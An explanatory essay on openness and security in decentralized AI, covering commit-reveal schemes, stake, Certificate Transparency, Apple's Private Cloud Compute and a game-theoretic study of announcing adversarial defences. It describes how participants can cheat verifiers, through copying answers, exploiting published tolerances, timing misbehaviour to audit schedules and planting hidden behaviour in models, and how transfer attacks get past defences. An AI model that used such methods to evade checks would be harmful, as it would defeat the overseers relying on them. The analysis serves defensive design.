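# Transparency and security in decentralized AI: when open verification helps and when it aids attackers

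## What open verification is and what an attacker can learn from it

Decentralized AI means AI systems that are built and run without a single company in charge. Independent people and organizations contribute data, computing power and checking, and they coordinate through shared rules. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* (Singh, Lu and colleagues) describes it as collaboration between parties who hold complementary assets and need no central overseer. Since most of these parties have never met, they rely on open verification, which means that outsiders can check the system themselves using published evidence that attackers can also read.

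A decentralized AI network might answer questions with a language model that a few thousand strangers, called workers, run on their own graphics cards. The network sends each question to several workers, and each returns an answer. Other strangers, called verifiers, score the answers, perhaps by rerunning the model and comparing results. The network publishes the scores and every hour divides a pot of digital tokens among the workers in proportion to their scores. Training can work the same way, except that each worker returns a proposed adjustment to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the verifiers measure whether the model improved. Bittensor, a network of this type, also pays its verifiers, which it calls validators.

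Participants in a decentralized AI network have little reason to trust one another. A worker can save electricity by running a smaller model and claiming to have run the large one. Singh and colleagues worry about such free riders, and about participants who tamper with the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it, which is harder to deter when the culprit is anonymous. Honest users lack computational integrity, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines as the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input. A company gets most of this assurance by owning the machines, but users who rely on strangers' machines have to check the computation.

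A system is open if anyone may inspect it and decentralized if its users need not trust any single operator, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A company can publish all its code and logs and still own every server. A network of ten thousand machines may run on secret scoring code or let one firm change the rules, and Allen and colleagues remark that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates, usually still relies on a central coordinator. Decentralized systems need not be fully open, since some of what participants contribute, such as hospital records, has to stay private.

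### What an attacker can take from the audit trail

A check's audit trail is the published record it relies on. In the network above, it might contain the scores, the answers or short fingerprints of them, checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), signed messages, logs of the software each machine ran, the test questions, and the scoring rule's code. An honest outsider uses this material to repeat the check, but an adaptive attacker, one who designs an attack around the published rule or record, can use it in four ways.

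The simplest attack is to copy another participant's answer. If the network shows scores or outputs while a round is still open, a participant can submit them as its own and get paid without doing the work.

The attacker can also learn how much error a check allows. Two graphics cards that run the same calculation correctly often produce slightly different numbers, because they round and add in a different order. A verifier who insisted on an exact match would reject honest workers, and so must allow some difference between the claimed result and the recomputed one, called the tolerance. If the published tolerance is 1 percent, a cheat knows that an error of 0.9 percent will pass the check.

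Attackers may find a weakness in the code and documentation, such as a scorer that checks only the last step of a long calculation. They may also learn from the record when to act. A worker who knows the audit schedule can behave well only on audit days, and a public warning about a flaw gives attackers a chance to exploit it before it is fixed.

An answer is useful to copy only until the round closes, so a short delay in publication may be enough to protect it. But an attacker who learns a margin or a weak point can use it for as long as the rule is in force, so delaying publication only postpones the problem.

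### Kerckhoffs's principle and the trouble with trained models

Cryptographers have argued about what to hide since at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

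Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the keys easily. Petitcolas reads the two requirements together as a general rule that a system should have as few secrets as possible, and that its owners should be able to replace them, because any secret is a place where the system can break.

Openly verifiable systems can still keep secrets. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a short blog post, explains why a key makes a better secret than an algorithm. Users can hold different keys in different places, which limits the damage from one leak, but algorithms are hard to vary this way. The difficulty of guessing a random key can also be calculated, since a key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that an attacker guesses how a secret scoring rule works.

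Hiding the design as well may add some protection, as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They object to relying on it, because owners of a hidden system tend to feel safer than they are and lose the help of outsiders who would have found and reported its flaws.

Machine-learning researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's principle for defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing whether a model withstands attack, tells evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the whole defence. It allows the defender to keep a small secret if the secret is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it, but both conditions are hard for a trained model to meet.

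The first consideration is whether the owner can replace a secret that leaks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes an image classifier that alters every picture with a secret key before the model processes it. The owner can change the key only by retraining the model, which takes far more work than changing a password. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds keys into the neural network, so that adversarial samples (inputs altered slightly to make a model err) made for one copy don't work on a copy with a different key. An attacker with access to one copy can still construct samples against that copy, and according to the paper, a separate key for each unit of a mass-market product costing a few dollars would be impractical. A large language model is even harder to replace, because its weights are billions of numbers produced by an expensive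 training run, and the owner has no spare set if they leak.

Extraction is the other difficulty, because every answer a model gives reveals information about it. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who builds a substitute for a hidden model, searches for inputs that fool the substitute, and tries them on the original. This often works because different models tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

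Hall and colleagues point to two further differences from ordinary security. First, developers of conventional software can publish its design and withhold private data, but training data shapes an AI system's behaviour, so a full account of the design may expose the data. Second, publishing a metric makes it easier to game, and by Goodhart's law a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They know of no good analogue in security research for a disclosure that itself makes the system less useful.

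That last difference matters a great deal for decentralized AI, where the scoring rule is the metric and workers' income depends on it. Hiding the rule makes it harder to game, but it also defeats the purpose of open verification, because outsiders can't tell whether the scores were assigned honestly.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In a 2004 article, Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, proposed judging a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He offered this in place of two contradictory slogans, the computer security experts' "there is no security through obscurity" and the military's "loose lips sink ships." Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes the article.

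| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publication is the better choice in the open-source cell, while secrecy is better in the military cell. Disclosure changes little in the public-domain cell. The choice is harder in the information-sharing cell. A warning about a fraud in progress is useful to other banks but also to the fraudsters, so it matters who receives it.

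Whether secrecy works depends largely on whether the attacker is trying for the first time. Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but after that people know where it is. How quickly secrecy stops working depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell one another. On all three counts, secrecy protects software poorly. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze the program for good. That would deter a burglar with a single attempt, but a hacker with many copies can ruin eleven and still get in.

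Swire also describes ways to keep secrecy useful. A defender can move hidden pits between attacks, so that what one attacker learned about their locations doesn't help the next. A hidden camera works even better, because an intruder learns nothing by walking past it. Similarly, a verifier in the network of strangers can wait until the answers are in and then pick at random which ones to recheck, so that attackers can't use earlier checks to predict the next ones.

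Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, no channel reaches only the friendly ones, and no one can order everyone to install a fix. A decentralized network fits this description closely. Repeated attempts are also easy, since a worker may submit thousands of answers and see a score for each. Secret rules would therefore probably not stay secret for long.

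Publishing them may still do harm. The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to others. Swire's article describes cases where one or more of these assumptions fail. A published tolerance clearly gives an attacker some help. Disclosure improves design only if people study the code and developers fix it promptly, a caveat that Hall and colleagues take from the security writer Bruce Schneier.

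The strongest theoretical support for openness comes from Park and Park's *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), which models hackers who choose which systems to search for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit them, usually for more money. Closed systems cost more to examine, so they attract hackers who expect larger rewards, who are disproportionately the bad ones. With enough hackers, a closed system is therefore more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by someone who will exploit it. The proof requires some good hackers for whom examining an open system costs nothing. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result doesn't automatically hold, although Park and Park expect it to in practice.

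*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns who discovers a flaw rather than what happens once it is public.

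How far either carries over to AI is uncertain. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that the balance depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would have discovered the knowledge anyway, and that AI researchers have borrowed conclusions from software security too readily. Swire's model can't settle such cases by itself. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* observes that the model rates factors as high or low rather than with numbers. It can therefore suggest that publishing a tolerance is risky, but not how risky, and is more useful for working out what to ask. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) similarly advises designers to consider what a system should be transparent about, and to whom.

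### Commitments, signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and stake

Designers have some choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four basic tools come up again and again.

A hash commitment commits someone to a piece of data without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches. Suppose Ana gives a worker 7 points out of 10. She appends a long random number to her score, hashes the two together and publishes the string. After the deadline she reveals the score and the number, and anyone can hash them again to confirm that she didn't change the score. Without the random number, a rival could hash all eleven possible scores and see which one matches. In a commit-reveal procedure, all parties publish commitments first and disclose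 their data only after a deadline, which prevents them from copying one another's answers until then.

A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it. For example, Ana keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. She signs "answer 12 scores 7 points", and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the check fails. The signature doesn't show whether 7 was a fair score or whether Ana worked it out herself, since she can also sign a score she copied.

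A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the usual toy example, Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, without telling him which is red and which is green. Ben holds one in each hand, hides them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again, and Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red. In the same way, a worker might prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the weights private. Allen and colleagues point out that the blockchain industry often uses "zero-knowledge"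 to mean a compact proof of correct computation, which may not hide anything.

Stake is money that a participant locks up to gain influence and, in some systems, forfeits if it cheats. Suppose cheating on a task saves a worker 1 token, verifiers recheck one task in fifty, and a worker caught cheating loses a stake of 100 tokens. The expected loss is 2 tokens per task, so cheating is unprofitable. With a stake of 30 tokens, the expected loss falls to 0.6 and cheating becomes profitable. This assumes that the worker can't predict which tasks the verifiers will recheck. If the audit trail reveals them in advance, the worker can cheat on the other forty-nine without risking its stake, however large it is.

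Any of these tools can be part of a badly designed system, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each case. First, what do the operators publish? Second, who benefits from it, and if attackers do, do they learn an answer, a margin, a weak point or a time to act? Third, is the remaining secret small, and can its owner replace it after a leak?

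## Public logs: Certificate Transparency and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An encrypted web connection begins with a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking who controls the site. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities, each of which can issue a certificate for any site, so a break-in at any one of them puts every site at risk.

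In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued many fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. *Uninvited Guests* (Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis) reports that attackers used the certificates to intercept the connections of many Iranian users. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it soon shut down. Google had no routine way to learn which certificates other companies were issuing in its name.

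In 2013, Google began Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. It is probably the best example in favor of publishing an audit trail, because it has worked for years across most of the web and researchers have measured what attackers gain from it.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. (For newer logs, the limit is usually one minute, according to a reply to Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*.) The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since April 2018, and Safari has a similar rule. By late 2025, Firefox and Edge also enforced the requirement, according to agwa.name's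 *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*.

The logs are effective because browsers reject certificates that authorities keep out of them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency, adds that requiring timestamps from different logs makes it harder for a dishonest authority to conspire with a log operator. An authority can still issue a bad certificate. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification of the system's second version, claims only that the people named in certificates can detect a bad one.

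### How an append-only log works

A log operator has to convince outsiders that a given certificate is in the log and that nobody has removed or altered earlier entries. Anyone could check both by downloading the entire log, but a log can hold a billion entries. Operators therefore arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, which makes both checks short.

The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

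```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any entry would change its hash and every hash above it, up to the root, so the root commits the operator to the whole list.

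Suppose a site owner wants to confirm that certificate 3 is in the log. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The owner hashes the certificate to get h3 and combines it with h4 to get h34. Combining that with h12 gives h1234, and combining h1234 with h5678 gives the root. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the tree, since nobody can practically fake a match.

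Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. Google's Pilot log had 1,077,308,203 entries when Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues downloaded it in October 2021 for *Certifiably Vulnerable* (2023). That is slightly more than 2³⁰, so most proofs would have needed 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte in total.

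A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Say the owner saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The owner combines the first two to recompute the old root, then uses all three to recompute the new one. If both match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The operator can still delete one of those entries, but can't then produce a proof that connects the new root to the old one.

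Both proofs depend on everyone seeing the same root. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a partition attack, in which a log shows different trees to different people, and an omission attack, in which a log signs a timestamp for a certificate but never adds the certificate. Laurie and colleagues concede that clients must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. In one partial remedy, Chrome users who opt in send the timestamps they encounter to a Google monitor, which checks that the logs added the corresponding certificates. In another, independent witnesses can jointly sign a root, although the process may stall if there are too few of them.

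Anyone can check the logs, but a few companies run them. In June 2024, five companies ran the ten active logs that met Chrome's policy, according to *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* (2024). Most site owners rely on monitoring services to read the logs for them, and Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that nothing in the system guarantees that these services behave correctly.

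### What the logs have caught

The best-known catch came in 2016, when Facebook was monitoring the logs and found certificates for some of its own domains that also covered names it didn't control. The logs gave Facebook a warning that DigiNotar's victims did not have. Pletinckx and colleagues report that the company detected the certificates within an hour and that they were revoked immediately.

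A small company can get much the same protection from a free or cheap monitoring service. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) examines attackers who take over forgotten addresses on cloud platforms, and recommends log monitoring because it typically alerts the owner within a few hours. Log monitoring will not detect an attacker who never requests a certificate.

Outsiders also use the logs to monitor the authorities. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency data is used to compromise WordPress before installation* credits the logs with exposing countless breaches of security policy by authorities. The most detailed examples come from *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018), which found 16 certificates from four authorities with invalid timestamps. One, from the Hungarian authority NetLock, named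 entirely different sites from the draft that the log had signed. All four authorities had made mistakes rather than committed fraud, and GlobalSign, which had issued 12 of the 16 certificates, fixed its software.

The same researchers searched the logs for names that imitated five well-known services and found more than 126,000 potential phishing domains, 63,000 of them imitating Apple. The logs' designers hadn't planned this use, but publishing the full record let outsiders find it.

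### What attackers take from the logs

A certificate contains the name of the server it protects, so anyone reading the logs can find new servers as they appear. Scheitle and colleagues counted millions of certificates for names beginning with "cpanel" or "webdisk", which suggest a management page where an attacker could try to guess passwords. They also used common prefixes from the logs to guess names that might exist elsewhere, and confirmed that 18.8 million of them did.

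To learn whether anyone was watching the logs, the researchers set up a honeypot, a decoy system that records who contacts it. In April 2018 they created eleven domain names, each containing twelve random characters, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates, which put the names in the logs. The first address lookups for the names arrived between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the log entries. Nine of the eleven names received a web connection within about two hours, and the other two received one days later. One machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports (numbered entry points to a computer) on the decoys.

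Pletinckx and colleagues repeated the experiment from March to September 2021 and added a control group of identical servers whose certificates were never logged. This time the first address query came after 23 seconds and the first web request after 84. Traffic rose again whenever a certificate was renewed. The difference was clearest on IPv6, the newer internet address system, which has so many addresses that nobody can try them all. The logged IPv6 server received about 2,700 packets and the unlogged one received none in 200 days. Keeping its name out of the log had protected the unlogged server, at least from strangers who would have had to guess its address.

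These figures come from a handful of servers, whereas Kondracki and colleagues created 4,657 certificates over ten weeks from November 2021. They recorded 1.5 million web requests from 31,898 addresses. The earliest request came 12 seconds after a certificate was created, and the first request to each name came after 5.9 minutes on average. The decoy names imitated famous brands, suggested vulnerable software, or were words for fruits, vegetables and colours. Most visitors went only to the imitation brands, and nearly 80 percent of those who visited that group made a single request, as a security company looking for phishing sites probably would.

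Much of this traffic may therefore come from defenders. Only 4.5 percent of the addresses appeared on a blocklist, but Kondracki and colleagues found 105 malicious campaigns, which tried to steal data, identify software or exploit flaws.

*Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (Bin Tanveer, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used certificates as one of several kinds of bait on unused IPv6 addresses, along with domain registrations, route announcements and entries in public address lists. Unsolicited traffic rose a thousandfold, but this figure combines the effects of all the baits. More than 90 percent of the scanning consisted of pings, which only test whether a machine responds.

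A few thousand extra probes hardly matter to a finished, well-maintained server, and Pletinckx and colleagues call the traffic fairly mild. Unfinished servers are in more danger. PortSwigger's *WordPress sites getting hacked within seconds of TLS certificates being issued* reports that attackers watched the logs to learn when new sites running WordPress, a popular publishing program, appeared, and seized them before their owners finished setting them up. The logs also help attackers find neglected sites, since a name whose certificate has expired without replacement may belong to a server that nobody updates. Pletinckx and colleagues found that sites still online with expired certificates tended to run older software with more known flaws.

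A longer delay before publication would have helped the WordPress owners, but it would also have given anyone holding a fraudulent certificate more time to use it and kept Facebook from catching its certificates within the hour. ForAllSecure's *Certificate Transparency Does More Harm Than Good* suggests that the logs may be a net negative for security. That seems hard to defend, because site owners could not have protected themselves against DigiNotar, but they can finish the setup before requesting a certificate or block outside visitors until it is done.

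### The dispute over hiding names

Some companies wanted to log certificates without revealing the full domain names in them. Symantec, then a large certificate authority, ran a log called Deneb explicitly to hide subdomains, the parts of a name that come before the registered domain. Others tried to standardize redaction, so that a log would show that a certificate existed for some name under example.com, but not that the name was payroll.example.com. They had a reasonable case, because a company's internal names can reveal its software, its suppliers and products it hasn't announced.

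However, redaction would have weakened the check. A large company that saw a redacted entry under its own domain might not be able to tell whether one of its departments had requested the certificate. Outsiders would have lost more. For example, the owner of a phishing site called appleid.apple.com-login.example, modelled on those that Scheitle and colleagues found, would have registered only com-login.example. A redacted log would have hidden "appleid.apple", the part that reveals the fraud.

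The supporters of full names won, at least in the specification. Laurie and colleagues require the draft sent to a log to be identical to the finished certificate, except for the field that holds the log's own evidence, so names can't be redacted. Owners can still get some privacy from a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under a domain without listing them. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that researchers can't discover every name from the logs for this reason. But servers that share a wildcard certificate often share its private key, so a thief who takes the key from one can impersonate them all.

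### Private Cloud Compute

Apple applied the same design to AI in 2024. Its phones run small models and send harder requests to larger models on Apple's servers, through a system called Private Cloud Compute. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody but the user can read the data, not even Apple. Customers would ordinarily have to trust such a promise, because a server's owner can change its software without telling anyone.

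Apple therefore records every production version of the server software in an append-only log. Before a phone sends a request, the server must prove which software it is running through attestation, a statement signed by its processor. The phone sends the data only if that software is publicly listed, a commitment that Willison (2024) called the most impressive part of the plan. If Apple installed a version that copied users' requests, phones would send requests to it only if Apple had listed it where researchers could find it.

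Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download the programs for each release and run a release, with minor modifications, on an ordinary Mac. Apple published source code for only some components, as MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports, so researchers have to study the others from the compiled programs, which is slower. Attackers can study the same material. According to 9to5Mac, Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for the most serious flaws, which gives people who find one a reason to report it rather than sell it.

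According to Apple's text, as reproduced on ComputerBase, the company has up to 90 days after logging a version of the software to publish it, or less if a relevant update is available sooner. The log entry commits Apple to that version, so it can't substitute a less harmful one later, but until publication a phone may be sending data to software that no outsider has examined.

Apple alone operates Private Cloud Compute, so the system is not decentralized. Apple designs the chips, writes the server software, owns the servers, decides what goes into the log, and writes the phone software that does the checking. Outsiders can take part only in the checking. Certificate Transparency at least divides the work among authorities, logs and browsers that belong to different companies. A decentralized network could borrow Apple's design and have several unrelated organizations keep the log, though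 it would also have to trust processors held by strangers.

### Signed model files

Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism would work for any kind of data, and developers have begun to use it for AI models. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, supports this. The publisher's program hashes every file in the model, signs the list of hashes and records the signature in a public log. Someone who downloads the model from a stranger can hash the files again to confirm that nobody has changed them.

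A signature alone would reveal tampering. The log also helps when an attacker steals the publisher's identity and signs a poisoned model. Anyone who accepts only logged signatures will reject the model unless the attacker logs it, and then the publisher can notice an entry it didn't make, much as Facebook noticed unexpected certificates for its domains. The downside is that competitors can see who signed something and when, although the hashes don't reveal the weights.

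Such an entry identifies the file that workers in a network are supposed to run. Confirming that a worker ran that file requires a separate check of the worker's output or machine.

A log entry also doesn't show that the file is safe. The phishing sites in the certificate logs had genuine certificates that were properly issued and logged. Similarly, a correctly signed model may contain hidden behaviour that its publisher planted or never noticed, and the software in Apple's log may have a flaw that nobody has reported. Somebody still has to test the model or read the program. The log then lets users confirm that they have the same version the testers examined.

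## Announcing a defence: an experiment on 181 image classifiers

Certificate logs publish full records, and Apple publishes whole programs. An operator can instead disclose only that its model has a defence against attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, used 181 image classifiers to test whether disclosing this helps an attacker. It sometimes did, but in their game analysis the defender never lost more than about one image in a hundred as a result.

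The attacks in the study use adversarial samples, usually called adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice. An altered photograph of a dog may look the same to a person, while the classifier confidently labels it a cat. A digital image stores each pixel's colour as numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker limits the change to each number to a budget, written ε. With a budget of 4/255, no number changes by more than 4.

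An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an image do the most damage, and one who can query the model can search by trial and error. A transfer attack needs neither kind of access. The attacker alters an image to fool a stand-in, a different model for the same task, and then sends that image to the target. An announcement about the target's defence might help the attacker choose a stand-in.

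### Nine attacks on two sets of images

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine published transfer attacks on two standard collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, and they used all 10,000 of its test images with a budget of 8/255. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and they used 5,000 of them with a budget of 4/255. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker.

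The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection. Some developers defend a classifier by training it on adversarial examples, some try to detect and reject altered images, and some clean every image before classifying it. Defences usually lower accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the undefended targets were right 94.02 percent of the time and the defended ones 87.72 percent. On ImageNet, the figures were 75.78 and 71.66 percent.

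Of the 181 models, 163 served as targets and 18 as stand-ins. Trying every defended model as a stand-in would have taken too much computing, so the researchers ranked the defended models by how well they withstood a direct attack and used the worst, median and best for each dataset. The table gives the percentage of test images that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. For defended stand-ins, it gives the range across those three models.

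| Target | No attack | Undefended stand-ins | Defended stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98 | 77.41 | 20.70 to 28.21 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28 | 14.82 | 19.43 to 21.28 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22 | 57.43 | 29.58 to 32.38 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34 | 30.04 | 31.75 to 32.72 |

Attackers did better, on average, when their stand-in matched the target, with both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, undefended stand-ins beat defended ones by 49.20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25.05 on ImageNet. Against defended targets, defended stand-ins beat undefended ones by only 4.61 and 1.71 points. Each figure is the smallest gap in the table for that comparison. On CIFAR-10, the 49.20 is 77.41 for undefended stand-ins minus 28.21 for the most successful defended one, and the 4.61 is 19.43 for the least successful defended stand-in minus 14.82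 for undefended ones.

The percentages include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Excluding those images, undefended stand-ins added 2.54 points of error to defended CIFAR-10 models, and even the least successful defended stand-in added 7.15, almost three times as much. In the shorter AAMAS conference version, Fenaux and colleagues average over the three defended stand-ins and report a ratio of up to 3.2.

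The effect of using a defended stand-in varied considerably between attacks. VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest, added 3.40 points of error to defended CIFAR-10 targets with undefended stand-ins and 17.19 with the median defended stand-in. Two weak attacks, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against defended ImageNet targets with undefended stand-ins. LGV caused undefended CIFAR-10 targets to misclassify up to 95.48 percent of images even with a defended stand-in. It retrains the stand-in before using it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this gradually removes the defence.

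The attacker doesn't seem to need an especially robust stand-in. In another test, with ten defended CIFAR-10 models, a stand-in's robustness was not consistently related to how well its adversarial examples transferred. The correlations were between −0.5 and 0.5, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### What the announcement costs

Matching helps the attacker, but a defender who says nothing may not hide much, since an attacker can guess that a careful operator defends its model. To account for such guesses, Fenaux and colleagues treat the encounter as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a defended or undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended stand-in. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice unless the defender announces its own, in which case the attacker chooses second, knowing what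 the defender chose.

For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, with the median defended stand-in, the attacker's success in percent is:

| Attacker's stand-in | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces an undefended model, the attacker practises on an undefended stand-in and succeeds 58.16 percent of the time. If it announces a defended model, the attacker switches to a defended stand-in and succeeds 36.41 percent of the time. A defender that announces its choice therefore picks the defended model.

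Now suppose the defender draws at random, runs the undefended model with probability q, and hides the result. The attacker can expect one of two success rates:

- with an undefended stand-in, 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q)
- with a defended stand-in, 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

As q rises, the first increases and the second falls. The defender keeps the larger of the two as low as possible by making them equal, at q = 0.2153, where both are 36.07. Hiding the draw lowers the result by 0.34 points. Running an undefended model about a fifth of the time helps because it does slightly better than a defended one against attackers who practised on defended models (34.84 against 36.41), and the attacker's best strategy is to practise on defended models about 95 percent of the time.

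Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, a defended model does better whichever stand-in the attacker uses, so the defender always uses a defended model and loses nothing by announcing this.

Across all nine attacks and both datasets, announcing loses the defender between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases. Fenaux and colleagues report average losses of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, but these averages leave out the cases with no loss. Including them lowers the averages to 0.25 and 0.22. A real attacker would also choose the best attack available. When the game allows this, the defender loses nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet, or about nine of the 5,000 test images.

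Even this small disadvantage depends mostly on how one counts errors. The undefended models are more accurate on ordinary images, which is a reason to include them in a random draw. If we count only the errors that an attack adds, the disadvantage appears in just four of the 18 cases in the same tables and is at most 0.27 points. A defender may reasonably care about total errors, but then much of its gain from the draw is ordinary accuracy rather than protection from attackers.

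Announcing a defence can help an attacker far more when the attacker would otherwise have guessed wrong. A VNI-FGSM attacker who always practises on undefended models succeeds 15.68 percent of the time against a defended CIFAR-10 target. If told about the defence, the attacker changes stand-ins and succeeds 29.47 percent of the time. Earlier benchmarks also used only undefended stand-ins, and Fenaux and colleagues estimate that this understated the damage to defended models by a factor of up to 3.73. A defender would be unwise to rely on attackers continuing to practise only on undefended models, since anyone can download defended ones and now has a published reason to practise on them.

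### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In this game, an announcing defender can only commit to one model or the other. It could instead announce that it runs an undefended model 21.53 percent of the time and keep each draw secret. An attacker who knows these odds still expects 36.07 percent with either stand-in, so the announcement does not help the attacker.

This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let M(i, j) be the attacker's success when the attacker makes choice i and the defender makes choice j. The defender picks j with probabilities q, and the attacker picks i with probabilities p. For any zero-sum game with finitely many choices, the theorem states that

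min over q of [max over i of Σⱼ qⱼ M(i, j)] = max over p of [min over j of Σᵢ pᵢ M(i, j)]

On the left, the defender publishes the best odds it can and the attacker responds to them. On the right, the attacker publishes odds and the defender responds. Since the two sides are equal, an attacker who plays well gets the same result whether or not it is told the defender's odds.

If the defender kept the same odds but revealed each draw, the attacker would match its attack to the result every time and succeed in 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09 percent of cases, about five points more than when the draw is secret. The defender could limit the increase to 0.34 points by always running the defended model.

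For the same reason, a verifier that rechecks one task in fifty can safely announce that rate. The defender can also publish a commitment to each draw beforehand and reveal the draw when that model goes out of service, so that over many rounds anyone can compare the draws with the announced odds.

Choosing a defence at random helps more when the options differ more. Suppose there are two defences, and an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time if the attacker practised on the one in use and 10 percent if they practised on the other. Announcing which defence is running gives the attacker a 40 percent success rate, while choosing it by a hidden coin toss lowers that to 25 percent. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated defences might bring larger gains, but they didn't test this.

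### Shared weaknesses, repeated attempts and workers who hold the model

There is some reason to doubt that the available defences differ enough. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. They practised on one public purifier and then attacked eight others, including simple filters, compression and more complex generative methods. The attack succeeded 80.4 percent of the time on average, with a budget of only 4/255. The practice purifier and the targets all fed the same classifier, so an attacker who had to guess the classifier too would probably do worse. Still, if practice on the wrong defence in the imaginary example succeeded 35 percent of the time instead of 10, the hidden coin toss would lower the attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points instead of 15.

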